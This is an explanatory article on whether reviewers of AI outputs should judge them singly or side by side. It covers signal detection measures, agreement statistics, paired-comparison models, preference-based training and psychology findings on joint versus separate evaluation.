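# Reviewing AI outputs side by side or one at a time

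## Ways of presenting outputs and ways of measuring review

People and AI models both review AI outputs such as summaries, translations, computer code and answers to questions. A reviewer can judge each output on its own (single review) or look at two or more together (side-by-side review). Companies face this choice when they collect human feedback for training, often as verdicts on which of two answers is better, and researchers face it when they measure how good a model is. Organisations also face it when they check a system already in use, where outputs tend to arrive one by one and someone has to decide whether to group them.

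Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice, and a reviewer has four AI summaries of it. In version A, one summary gives 30 days and the other three give 60. In version B, all four give 30. In version C, three give 30 and one gives 60.

A reviewer who reads the summaries one at a time and looks up the notice clause each time catches every wrong one in all three versions, but this takes time. A reviewer who reads only the summary notices no error in any version, because 30 days is an ordinary notice period.

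Side by side, a reviewer can see that the summaries in version A disagree without opening the lease. A reviewer who sides with the majority correctly flags the one wrong summary. Version C shows the same three-to-one split, but there siding with the majority means flagging the only correct summary and passing three wrong ones. In both versions, the disagreement gives the reviewer a reason to check one particular clause of the lease, and a single look settles all four summaries. Version B shows no disagreement, so the reviewer has no such prompt and may well take the four matching figures as confirmation. Errors that all the outputs share are therefore the hard case for side-by-side review.

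### Arrangements of outputs

The four summaries are a matched batch, a set of outputs that all answer the same input. Reviewers can see such a batch all at once or in pairs. *EvalAssist* (2025), a tool for people who set up AI models as evaluators, offers direct assessment of single outputs and comparison of every pair. Comparing every pair of N outputs takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is six for the four summaries and 45 for ten outputs.

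A mixed batch contains outputs for different inputs, such as summaries of four different leases. If one summary gives a notice period of 30 days and another gives 60, the difference is little evidence of an error, since the leases themselves may differ. The reviewer might still notice that one summary omits the notice period.

Single and side-by-side review are less distinct in practice than in theory, because single review only keeps other outputs out of view, and the reviewer may well remember some of them. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations, with one, two, three or four translations of the same document on the screen. Each document came in twelve versions (ten translations and two repeats), which the reviewers worked through over twelve, six, four or three screens. Even those who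 saw one translation per screen therefore saw the others in turn, and they could go back and change earlier marks.

In medical screening, "batch" instead means an uninterrupted run of single reviews. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the protocol for a trial in English breast screening, describes batches of 30 to 50 women's mammograms that a reader typically works through without a break. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*, treated a batch as ending when the reader paused for at least 15 minutes. The reader judges each woman's images separately rather than comparing women with one another, so results about the length or order of these batches concern pace, fatigue and expectation more than comparison.

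### What reviewers see and what they answer

How many outputs to show and what to ask the reviewer are separate choices. A reviewer who sees four summaries could be asked to score each one, rank them, or mark every wrong statement. In version B, a reviewer who has to name the best summary will pick one, perhaps for its clear style, and that answer will not show that the notice period is wrong.

Studies often change the display and the question at once. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five AI judges (language models that grade outputs) on 403 pairs of responses, where only one response in each pair used information about the user appropriately. When the judges scored each response singly from 1 to 5, the appropriate one got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. When they were shown both and had to choose the better one, they were right 89.0% of the time. Most of this gap may come from the coarse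 scale rather than from any failure to detect the fault, because the single scores tied in 35.9% of pairs and favored the worse response in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would raise single scoring to about 81%.

Other experiments change one thing at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators three tasks: mark the errors in one translation, mark the errors in two translations shown together, or pick the better of two without marking anything. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when the translators always agree. For English to German, alpha was 0.23 with one translation, 0.36 with two, and 0.24 when the translators just picked the better one. Showing a second translation therefore improved agreement in the German data only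 when the translators still had to mark errors. For Chinese to English, the figures were much closer (0.22, 0.25 and 0.24). The single annotations dated from 2023 and the others from 2024, so the gap in time could explain some of the difference between them.

AI judges can show the reverse pattern. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 2,985 pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. When the model gave its verdicts without written reasoning, its accuracy was 88.0% when it scored each answer separately, 87.6% when it scored both in one prompt, and 90.5% when it was asked which was better. Accuracy therefore rose only when the prompt asked for a comparison. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was most accurate when scoring answers separately, at 79.3%, compared with 76.8% when scoring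 both in one prompt and 68.6% when asked which was better.

### Hits, false alarms and the readiness to flag

The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. In version A of the lease case, the reviewer who sides with the majority has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%. In version C, the same reviewer has a hit rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 100%.

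A hit rate means little by itself, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is how well a reviewer tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever their readiness to flag. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of a fault the reviewer needs before flagging. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas, here with H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

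d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The value of c is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag outputs and negative for one who flags them readily. The formulas assume that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for faulty and sound outputs.

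Research on language technology more often reports precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty. Recall is the same as the hit rate. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

The table gives all of these for three imaginary reviewers. Each checks the same 100 outputs, of which 20 are faulty and 80 sound.

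| Reviewer | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Hit rate (recall) | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 60% | 60% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Ben | 16 | 20 | 80% | 25% | 44% | 57% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Cara | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 67% | 73% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Ben catches four more faulty outputs than Ann but raises twelve more false alarms. His d′ is practically the same as hers, so he is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones and flags on weaker evidence. Cara catches as many faulty outputs as Ben with no more false alarms than Ann, so her sensitivity is higher than theirs. An experiment that counted only hits would score Ben and Cara the same. A side-by-side display that changed Ann's results to match Ben's would have the same effect as telling her to flag whenever in doubt.

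Precision and F1 also depend on how common faults are. If Ann, with the same two rates, checks 1,000 outputs of which 20 are faulty, she flags 12 faulty ones and 98 sound ones. Her precision drops from 60% to 11%, but her d′ does not change. However, precision and recall can be used when reviewers mark errors inside a text, while d′ cannot, because it requires a false-alarm rate and there is no natural count of the places where reviewers rightly marked nothing.

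Shifts like the one from Ann to Ben do happen. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's stated requirements. The experimenters varied only how the evidence was labelled and the accompanying account of how the recommendation had been checked. When the evidence had no label saying which restaurant it described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, while hits stayed at 99% to 100%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66, and c went from −0.94 to −1.59. The models had become more suspicious but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. With hit rates so close to 100%, d′ depends heavily on a statistical correction for extreme values, so the rise in false alarms is more reliable than the change in d′.

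Radiologists seem to drift the other way over a long run of single items. From 2.9 million readings in Norway, Backmann and colleagues estimated a hit rate of 88.6% at the tenth position in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th. (Medical papers call this rate "sensitivity", a term also used for d′.) The false-alarm rate fell too, from 5.2% to 4.1%. d′ was about 2.8 at both positions, so the readers had mostly become less willing to flag. The study counted a miss only when the second radiologist had caught the cancer. It left out cancers that both missed, so the true hit rates must be lower.

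### Agreement, speed and errors caught

Annotator agreement measures how often two reviewers, or one reviewer on two occasions, give the same verdict. It does not measure correctness, since two reviewers who both pass all four summaries in version B agree perfectly but miss four errors.

Agreement can also be high because faults are rare. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* covers 401,682 women, each with two independent readers. At repeat screenings, the first reader recalled 3.90% of women for further tests and the second recalled 3.61%. Two readers who recalled women at random at those rates would still agree on about 93% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of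 LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) describes three AI evaluators that had high percentage agreement but low kappa on one question, where they put nearly all answers in the same class.

A high kappa shows that judges agree but doesn't show that their judgments are correct. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges agreed closely on whether answers to riddles were right, and they shared about two-thirds of their errors. A single judge's consistency across repeated scoring is no better a guide to correctness. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 responses three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, yet their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters.

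More elaborate consistency statistics have the same limit. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. To measure how often a reviewer errs, a researcher needs gold labels, which are verdicts treated as correct for the test. These may come from experts or from an experimenter who planted the errors.

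The translation study by Zouhar and colleagues had no gold labels, but it could still measure speed and agreement. With three translations on the screen instead of one, reviewers took 53.7 seconds per passage instead of 77.8, and the average gap between two reviewers' scores narrowed from 20.0 to 17.0 points out of 100. They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. Without gold labels, the data are not enough to tell whether comparison cleared up false alarms or reviewers stopped looking for some real errors.

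*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) used gold labels from expert linguists, who marked errors in English-to-Russian translations. Reviewers without formal training in translation then marked the same texts, either one at a time or side by side. Recall was 39.3% side by side and 31.8% one at a time, while precision was almost the same (47.1% and 46.4%). As in Cara's case, reviewers caught more errors, and about the same share of their marks were correct. Side-by-side review saved little time, taking about 1,625 hours per 10,000 translations instead of 1,717.

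However, the experts had also worked side by side, so the gold labels may favour the kind of error that comparison reveals, and some of the human gain could be an artefact. When Popov and colleagues gave three language models two translations at once, precision tended to rise and recall to fall, which this bias cannot explain. For Gemini 3 Flash, precision rose from 49.1% to 53.7% while recall fell from 38.9% to 32.5%.

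## Judging one output against a standard and against another output

A reviewer scoring a single output has to compare it with a standard, such as a rubric, a source document or a sense of what 7 out of 10 looks like. A reviewer who sees two outputs can also compare them with each other. People often find this easier, partly because they are far better at noticing differences than at placing things on a scale. Another reason is statistical and applies to any reviewer whose scores contain error.

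### Absolute and relative judgement

In the 1950s psychologists measured how finely people can place a single item on a scale. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment in which listeners heard one tone at a time and identified it by its assigned number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. With any number of tones, each answer carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to sorting tones into about six classes without error. Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 made little difference, so the limit did not arise because the tones were too close together. Listeners could distinguish about five levels of loudness, and tasters about four levels of saltiness. The average across the scales Miller surveyed was 6.5 levels.

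People can make much finer distinctions when they compare. Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, estimates that listeners comparing two tones can distinguish about 2,000 steps across the same range of pitches.

Miller's limit is looser for things that differ in many respects at once, as AI outputs do. When tones varied in six attributes and listeners rated each attribute separately, they could distinguish about 150 classes (7.2 bits), although their accuracy on each attribute fell. Miller listed relative judgement and judging more attributes as ways round the limit, and a checklist or set of error categories uses the second. The limit therefore matters most for a single overall quality score, and has little effect on whether a reviewer will spot a wrong notice period in a lease summary.

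Laming goes further and argues that there is no absolute judgement and that people compare each item with the one before it. His main evidence is from long series of loudness estimates. Estimates of successive tones were closely correlated when the tones were similar, and much less so when they were far apart. Lockhead, in *Absolute Judgments Are Relative*, likewise argues that people judge intensities in relation to context and memory.

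A 1928 experiment on lifted weights seems to count against this. In the usual version, people lift a standard weight and then a second one, and say which is heavier. When two psychologists left out the standard, people judged the remaining weights about as precisely as before. Laming thinks the earlier weights in the series served as the standard. If he is right, a person who reviews many similar outputs one at a time is already comparing them, and a side-by-side display will add less than it would for someone who sees one output with nothing before it. An AI judge that scores each output in a fresh prompt has no earlier outputs to compare it with. However, most of this evidence concerns simple sensations, and Laming accepts that everyday judgements rarely yield data that could test the theory.

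### What subtraction removes and what it adds

Suppose that a score has three parts:

score = quality + leniency + noise

Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score everything high or low. Noise is whatever else varies from one judgement to the next. If one reviewer scores outputs A and B with the same leniency, then

score of A − score of B = (quality of A − quality of B) + (noise of A − noise of B)

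The leniency has gone, but there are now two lots of noise. If they are independent, the variance of the noise doubles.

Suppose output A deserves 70 points and output B deserves 66. Dan scores everything 8 points too low, and Eve scores everything 6 points too high. If Dan scores A and Eve scores B, A gets 62 and B gets 72, so the worse output gets the higher score. If Dan scores both, they get 62 and 58, and if Eve scores both, they get 76 and 72. Either way, the order is right and the gap is still 4 points.

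With noise added, the order will sometimes be wrong. Suppose leniency varies across reviewers with a standard deviation of 10 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. When different reviewers score A and B, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 10² + 2 × 5²), or 15.8 points, and A scores higher 60% of the time. When the same reviewer scores both, the standard deviation falls to √(2 × 5²), or 7.1 points, and A scores higher 71% of the time.

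Comparison can also increase error. Suppose B's quality is already known and the aim is to measure A's. With the figures above, a single score for A has a typical error of √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 points, while measuring A by its difference from B has an error of 7.1. But if training reduces the standard deviation of reviewers' leniency to 3 points, the single score's error falls to 5.8, while the comparison's stays at 7.1. In this model, comparison is more accurate when leniency varies more than noise does.

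The two outputs also don't have to be on the screen together. Dan's harshness cancels just as well if he scores A on Monday and B on Tuesday, as long as he is equally harsh on both days. Showing the outputs together only helps with harshness that changes between the two judgements. Researchers can remove consistent harshness in other ways. In their translation experiments, Song and colleagues had the same three translators judge every translation of a given document, then put each translator's error scores on a common scale.

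### Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the mathematics of paired comparison in the 1920s. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He supposed that each item produces an impression that fluctuates along a bell curve, with a centre S (the item's scale value) and a standard deviation σ. A person prefers item 1 whenever its impression happens to be the higher of the two. The law is

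S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the z-value of the proportion of judgements that favour item 1, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. Thurstone's example of a positive correlation was a judge in a generous mood, who sees slightly more merit than usual in both handwriting specimens. This is the same leniency as in the previous example, where r would be 0.8. A higher r makes the square root smaller, so the same difference in quality produces a more consistent preference.

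The correlation can also be negative. An unusually good specimen may make its neighbour look worse, which exaggerates the difference between them. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting, and much stronger for lifted weights and shades of grey.

In the simplest version, which he called Case V, all items fluctuate equally and independently. With σ as the unit, the law becomes

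S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 x₁₂

If 76% of judgements favour item 1, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the items are one unit apart. Thurstone derived the law for one person judging the same pair many times. Applying it to many people who each judge the pair once requires a further assumption, which he warned could fail if the group were split by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. Reviewers who disagree about whether style matters more than accuracy would be such a group.

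Most current work uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p, and the probability that item i beats item j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If each strength is written as p = eˢ, the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

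so only the difference between the two scores matters, as in Thurstone's law. The main change is that a logistic curve replaces the bell curve, which makes the arithmetic easier.

Either model can place items on one scale even if nobody has compared them directly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies these odds to get 9 to 1, so it predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. This only works when a chain of comparisons links the items. If reviewers compare summaries 1 to 5 only with each other, and summaries 6 to 10 only with each other, the data cannot show which group is better.

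### One item or two

Signal detection theory gives a more exact figure for the advantage of having two items. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1, so that the average evidence of a fault is one standard deviation higher for faulty outputs than for sound ones. The reviewer sees one output and says whether it is faulty. If faulty and sound outputs are equally common and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion is halfway between the two averages, at d′/2, as Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains. The share of correct verdicts is then

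Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5) = 69.1%

where Φ is the reverse of the function z, and turns a distance along the bell curve back into a proportion.

Now the reviewer sees two outputs, knows that exactly one is faulty, and picks the more suspicious one. The difference between the two pieces of evidence averages d′, but its standard deviation is √2, because both pieces are noisy. The reviewer is right whenever the difference points the right way, which happens with probability

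Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 76.0%

| d′ | One output, faulty or not | Two outputs, which is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 98.3% |

The reviewers in the middle and right-hand columns are equally sharp. The one in the right-hand column is more accurate because they have two pieces of evidence for one decision. If B looks sound, that is a reason to suspect A. Researchers correct for this by dividing by √2 when they calculate d′ from two-item choices. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that experiments on detecting a signal have confirmed the predicted advantage, but that the prediction sometimes fails when people have to discriminate between two signals.

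This works only if the evidence is graded. A reviewer might mark each output only as "faulty" or "sound", with 69.1% accuracy, and then pick the one marked faulty, tossing a coin if the marks match. The final choice would be right 69.1% of the time, so the second output would not improve accuracy. To reach 76%, the reviewer has to keep track of how suspicious each output looked.

Coarse scores can hide differences that an AI judge detects. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, without written reasoning, and its most probable scores tied in 17% of pairs. The experimenters then averaged the nine possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This average favoured the right answer in 72% of the tied pairs and raised overall accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. When they asked the model directly which answer was better, its most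 probable verdict was right 89.7% of the time. Averaging the single scores therefore gave more than half of the apparent benefit of comparison.

A two-item choice also removes the need for a fixed criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that industrial inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they have become less willing to flag items. Having to pick one item from each pair prevents this drift, although a preference for the left-hand item would still bias the results. For an ideal observer, accuracy in the two-item task equals the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every possible criterion, as *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains.

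In practice, a pair may not contain exactly one faulty output. If 20% of outputs are faulty and the faults are independent, 64% of pairs contain no faulty output, 32% contain one and 4% contain two. A reviewer who must name the worse output in each pair will flag a sound output whenever neither is faulty and miss a faulty one whenever both are.

### When rankings beat ratings

Scores seem to hold more information than choices, because two scores also show which item is higher. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this argument in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the higher number in each pair. The experimenters then turned the numbers into choices by comparing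 consecutive answers, counting a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error from scores | Error from direct choices | Median time, scores | Median time, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines* | 31% | 29% | 342 s | 251 s |
| Areas of circles | 18% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 46% | 40% | 525 s | 144 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 17% | 13% | 70 s | 31 s |
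| Distances between cities | 46% | 17% | 305 s | 84 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 31% | 20% | 134 s | 66 s |
| Relevance of search results* | 27% | 22% | 185 s | 105 s |

*No correct answer was available, so the figure is the rate of disagreement between participants.

Direct choices had less error in all seven tasks. Consistent leniency cannot explain this, because both numbers converted into each comparison came from the same person, so any constant bias cancelled out. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The completion times are less informative, because they cover whole tasks and a choice between two items conveys less information than two numbers.

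The spelling task is the closest to checking outputs for faults. Of the five tasks with correct answers, it was the one where comparing instead of scoring reduced error by the smallest percentage. People who chose which of two paragraphs had more misspellings were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paragraphs were different texts, so people could not spot a mistake in one by seeing the correct word in the other, as they might in a matched batch.

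Choices can have less error per judgement and still give worse final estimates, because each choice is only a yes or no. To test this, the experimenters repeatedly drew five people from each group and estimated the true values from their answers, using Thurstone's model for the choices. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from choices and 0.330 from scores. For spelling mistakes, the errors were similar, at 0.358 and 0.350. Choices gave a better rank order in all three tasks tested. But the experimenters had rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values, so the test did not measure whether choices could recover the overall level.

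The theory in the same paper compares the worst-case error of the best possible estimate under each method. For n judgements of d items, the average squared error per item from scores is dσ²/n, where σ is the noise in a score. The error from choices scales with d and n in the same way, so the better method depends on the noise and on how widely the items differ in quality, not on the number of items or judgements. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a follow-up, gives two thresholds for the noise in choices. Choices are better below the lower threshold, scores are better above the higher one, and the bounds do not show which is better in between. The 2014 bounds are very loose, and guarantee an advantage for choices only if their noise variance is less than one-eightieth of that for scores. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot in which reviewers try both methods on a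 few items with known answers.

The theory also helps in deciding which pairs to compare. Comparing each item with a modest number of others, in a well-connected pattern, gives errors that scale the same way as comparing every pair. The estimates are much worse when two tightly connected groups have only one link between them, because the estimated gap between the groups depends entirely on that link. Comparing very unequal items also gives little information, because if A beats B every time, the result doesn't show how much better A is.

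Research on how people rate each other also supports comparison. *Is It All Relative?*, a review of research on job performance, attitudes and personality, found that ratings were more valid when raters compared a person with others than when they used a scale that didn't mention anyone else.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Schools and examination researchers have used paired comparison to mark work that is hard to score with a rubric, such as essays and design portfolios. Teachers look at a series of pairs and choose the better piece in each. Software then fits a Bradley–Terry type of model to their choices and puts all the work on one scale. The adaptive version uses earlier results to pair pieces that seem close in quality, since an obvious mismatch would waste the teacher's time.

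The reported reliability is often very high. *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (Pollitt, 2012) gives 0.96 for children's writing. The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, is the share of the spread in estimated quality that reflects real differences between the pieces of work, as the judges see them, rather than estimation error.

Adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley, 2015) used simulations to show that the figure could be high even when the simulated judgements were random. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck is then paired with other lucky winners. If it wins again, its estimate rises further because its opponents were rated highly, while the estimates of unlucky losers fall in the same way. The estimates spread out, and the formula counts much of that spread as real differences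 between the essays.

Without adaptive pairing, high reliability takes many comparisons. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement*, estimated from 49 assessments that a reliability of 0.70 needs 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 needs 26 to 37. Reliability measures agreement, so teachers who all favoured neat handwriting could reach a genuine 0.90.

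### The missing zero point

Suppose that output A has a quality of 80 and output B has 70. Now take 50 points from each, leaving 30 and 20. The difference is still 10, so under both Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model reviewers will prefer A exactly as often as before. In general,

(quality of A + k) − (quality of B + k) = quality of A − quality of B

for any constant k. Adding the same amount to every output in a batch leaves every pairwise preference unchanged. Thurstone accordingly called the origin of his scale arbitrary, and Shah and colleagues fix it by requiring the qualities to add up to zero.

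No number of pairwise preferences can establish that both outputs are bad. If four lease summaries all give 30 days instead of 60, reviewers could compare them a thousand times and rank them very precisely, but the ranking wouldn't show that all four are wrong.

Reviewers comparing two outputs can be allowed to answer "both bad". Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed AI models, has offered this option as well as an ordinary tie. It shows when neither output is good enough, but "both bad" is an absolute judgement, so it depends on how lenient the reviewer is. The analysis also has to use the answer. Rating code that the site released in 2023 counted both kinds of tie as half a win for each model, so the ratings did not reflect the difference. An "about the same" option, like the one Song and colleagues gave their translators, does not show whether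 the outputs are equally good or equally bad.

Another reply is to include an anchor, an output whose quality is already known. If the anchor is only just acceptable, an output that reliably beats it is acceptable too. Under Case V, an output that loses to the anchor in 76% of comparisons is one unit below the pass mark. A single anchor can set the level for every output linked to it by comparisons. The anchor needs careful checking, though, because an error it shares with the new output will not show up as a difference. It is also hard to see how one anchor could work for mixed batches.

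Reviewers can also score both outputs, or mark the errors in both, while viewing them side by side. This still gives a verdict on each output, and the translation experiments described earlier used it. But it improves the estimate of the difference between the outputs much more than the estimate of their overall level. A harsh reviewer like Dan scores both outputs low, so his harshness cancels out of the gap between the scores but remains in their average. With a leniency of 10 points and noise of 5, as in the earlier example, the gap has an error of 7.1 points. The average has an error of √(10² + 5²/2), or 10.6 points, barely better than the 11.2 for one output scored alone.

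### Preferences as training data

Comparisons entered the training of modern AI systems largely through work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two clips of an AI agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They used a Bradley–Terry-type formula to fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts such preferences, and trained the agent to score well on it. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. People could also call two clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them, but neither answer meant that both were bad.

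OpenAI applied the approach to its language model InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, had people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise preferences, so one reading of a batch produced a lot of data. For each pair, training reduced the quantity

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(better) − r(worse)))]

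where r is the reward model's score. This is small when the model puts the better answer well ahead. Since only the difference counts, the scores had no natural zero, and the researchers shifted them so that answers written by people averaged zero. That is a form of anchor, although it marks the average human answer and not the absence of errors.

Developers still train on preferences, sometimes without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself. For mathematics and programming, many developers have added rewards based on checking each output, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. Unlike a preference, an automatic check can fail every answer in a batch. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its 2025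 model R1 with automatic checks for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general helpfulness.

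## How comparison changes which features count

An output has many features, such as accuracy, completeness, length and tone. Experiments with people and with AI judges suggest that putting two outputs together changes how much each feature counts. Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model don't account for this, because they give each output a single quality value that stays the same whether a reviewer sees the output alone or next to another.

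### Features that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger one, according to the website Read the Sequences. Students who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one. The $4 gap between the separate groups could have been chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was highly significant (p < 0.001).

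Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that a feature has little influence in single review if people don't know what a good value would be. When they see two values together, they can tell which is better, so the feature gains weight. In Hsee's music dictionary study, most students didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot, but they all knew that a torn cover was a defect. A torn cover looks bad with or without a comparison, so its relative weight falls when the dictionaries are compared.

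If ignorance of the usual values causes the reversal, then telling people those values should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had less sound distortion (0.003% instead of 0.01%), while the other held 20 discs instead of five. Half the students also learned that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

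| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |

Students who knew the range preferred the player with better sound even when they saw only one player. A good rubric might therefore give reviewers some of the information they would get from seeing a second output.

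The contents of a rubric also matter. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. Without other information, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. Students who knew that the average score was 1,250 rated applicants above the average clearly higher than those below it, but hardly distinguished 1,100 from 1,200 or 1,300 from 1,400. Students who knew the best and worst possible scores gave average ratings of 3.0 for 1,100, 4.0 for 1,200, 6.5 for 1,300 and 8.3 for 1,400. By analogy, a rubric that only describes an acceptable summary may help reviewers pass or fail summaries, while examples of very good and very bad summaries should help them grade how good each one is.

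When reviewers see one output at a time, small visible blemishes can have too much influence. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), some people saw only one set of dinnerware. Those who saw 24 intact pieces judged their set more favourably than those who saw the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw both sets, the preference reversed. A reviewer of AI outputs could similarly mark down a thorough answer for a typo and pass a tidy one that leaves out half the material.

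### Differences that comparison inflates

Comparison can also make people care about differences that would hardly affect them otherwise. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine selling a book of their own poems. Some students compared four sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them, on a scale from 1 to 9. The others considered only one figure.

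| Copies sold | 0 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, all four figures compared | 1.66 | 3.34 | 6.26 | 8.54 |
| Happiness, one figure considered | 2.18 | 7.14 | 7.57 | 7.86 |

Students who saw a single sales figure for a book cared whether it had sold at all, but hardly cared whether it had sold 80 copies or 240. Those who compared the figures expected the difference between 80 and 240 to matter a great deal. Hsee and Zhang call this distinction bias. They argue that comparison inflates differences of degree, such as 80 or 160 copies, but not differences of kind, such as some copies or none. The effect disappeared when the figures were grades from A to D, which students knew how to interpret without a comparison.

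*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, later repeated two of the experiments. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Distinction Bias*, lists the overall result as mixed, although the poetry experiment did replicate.

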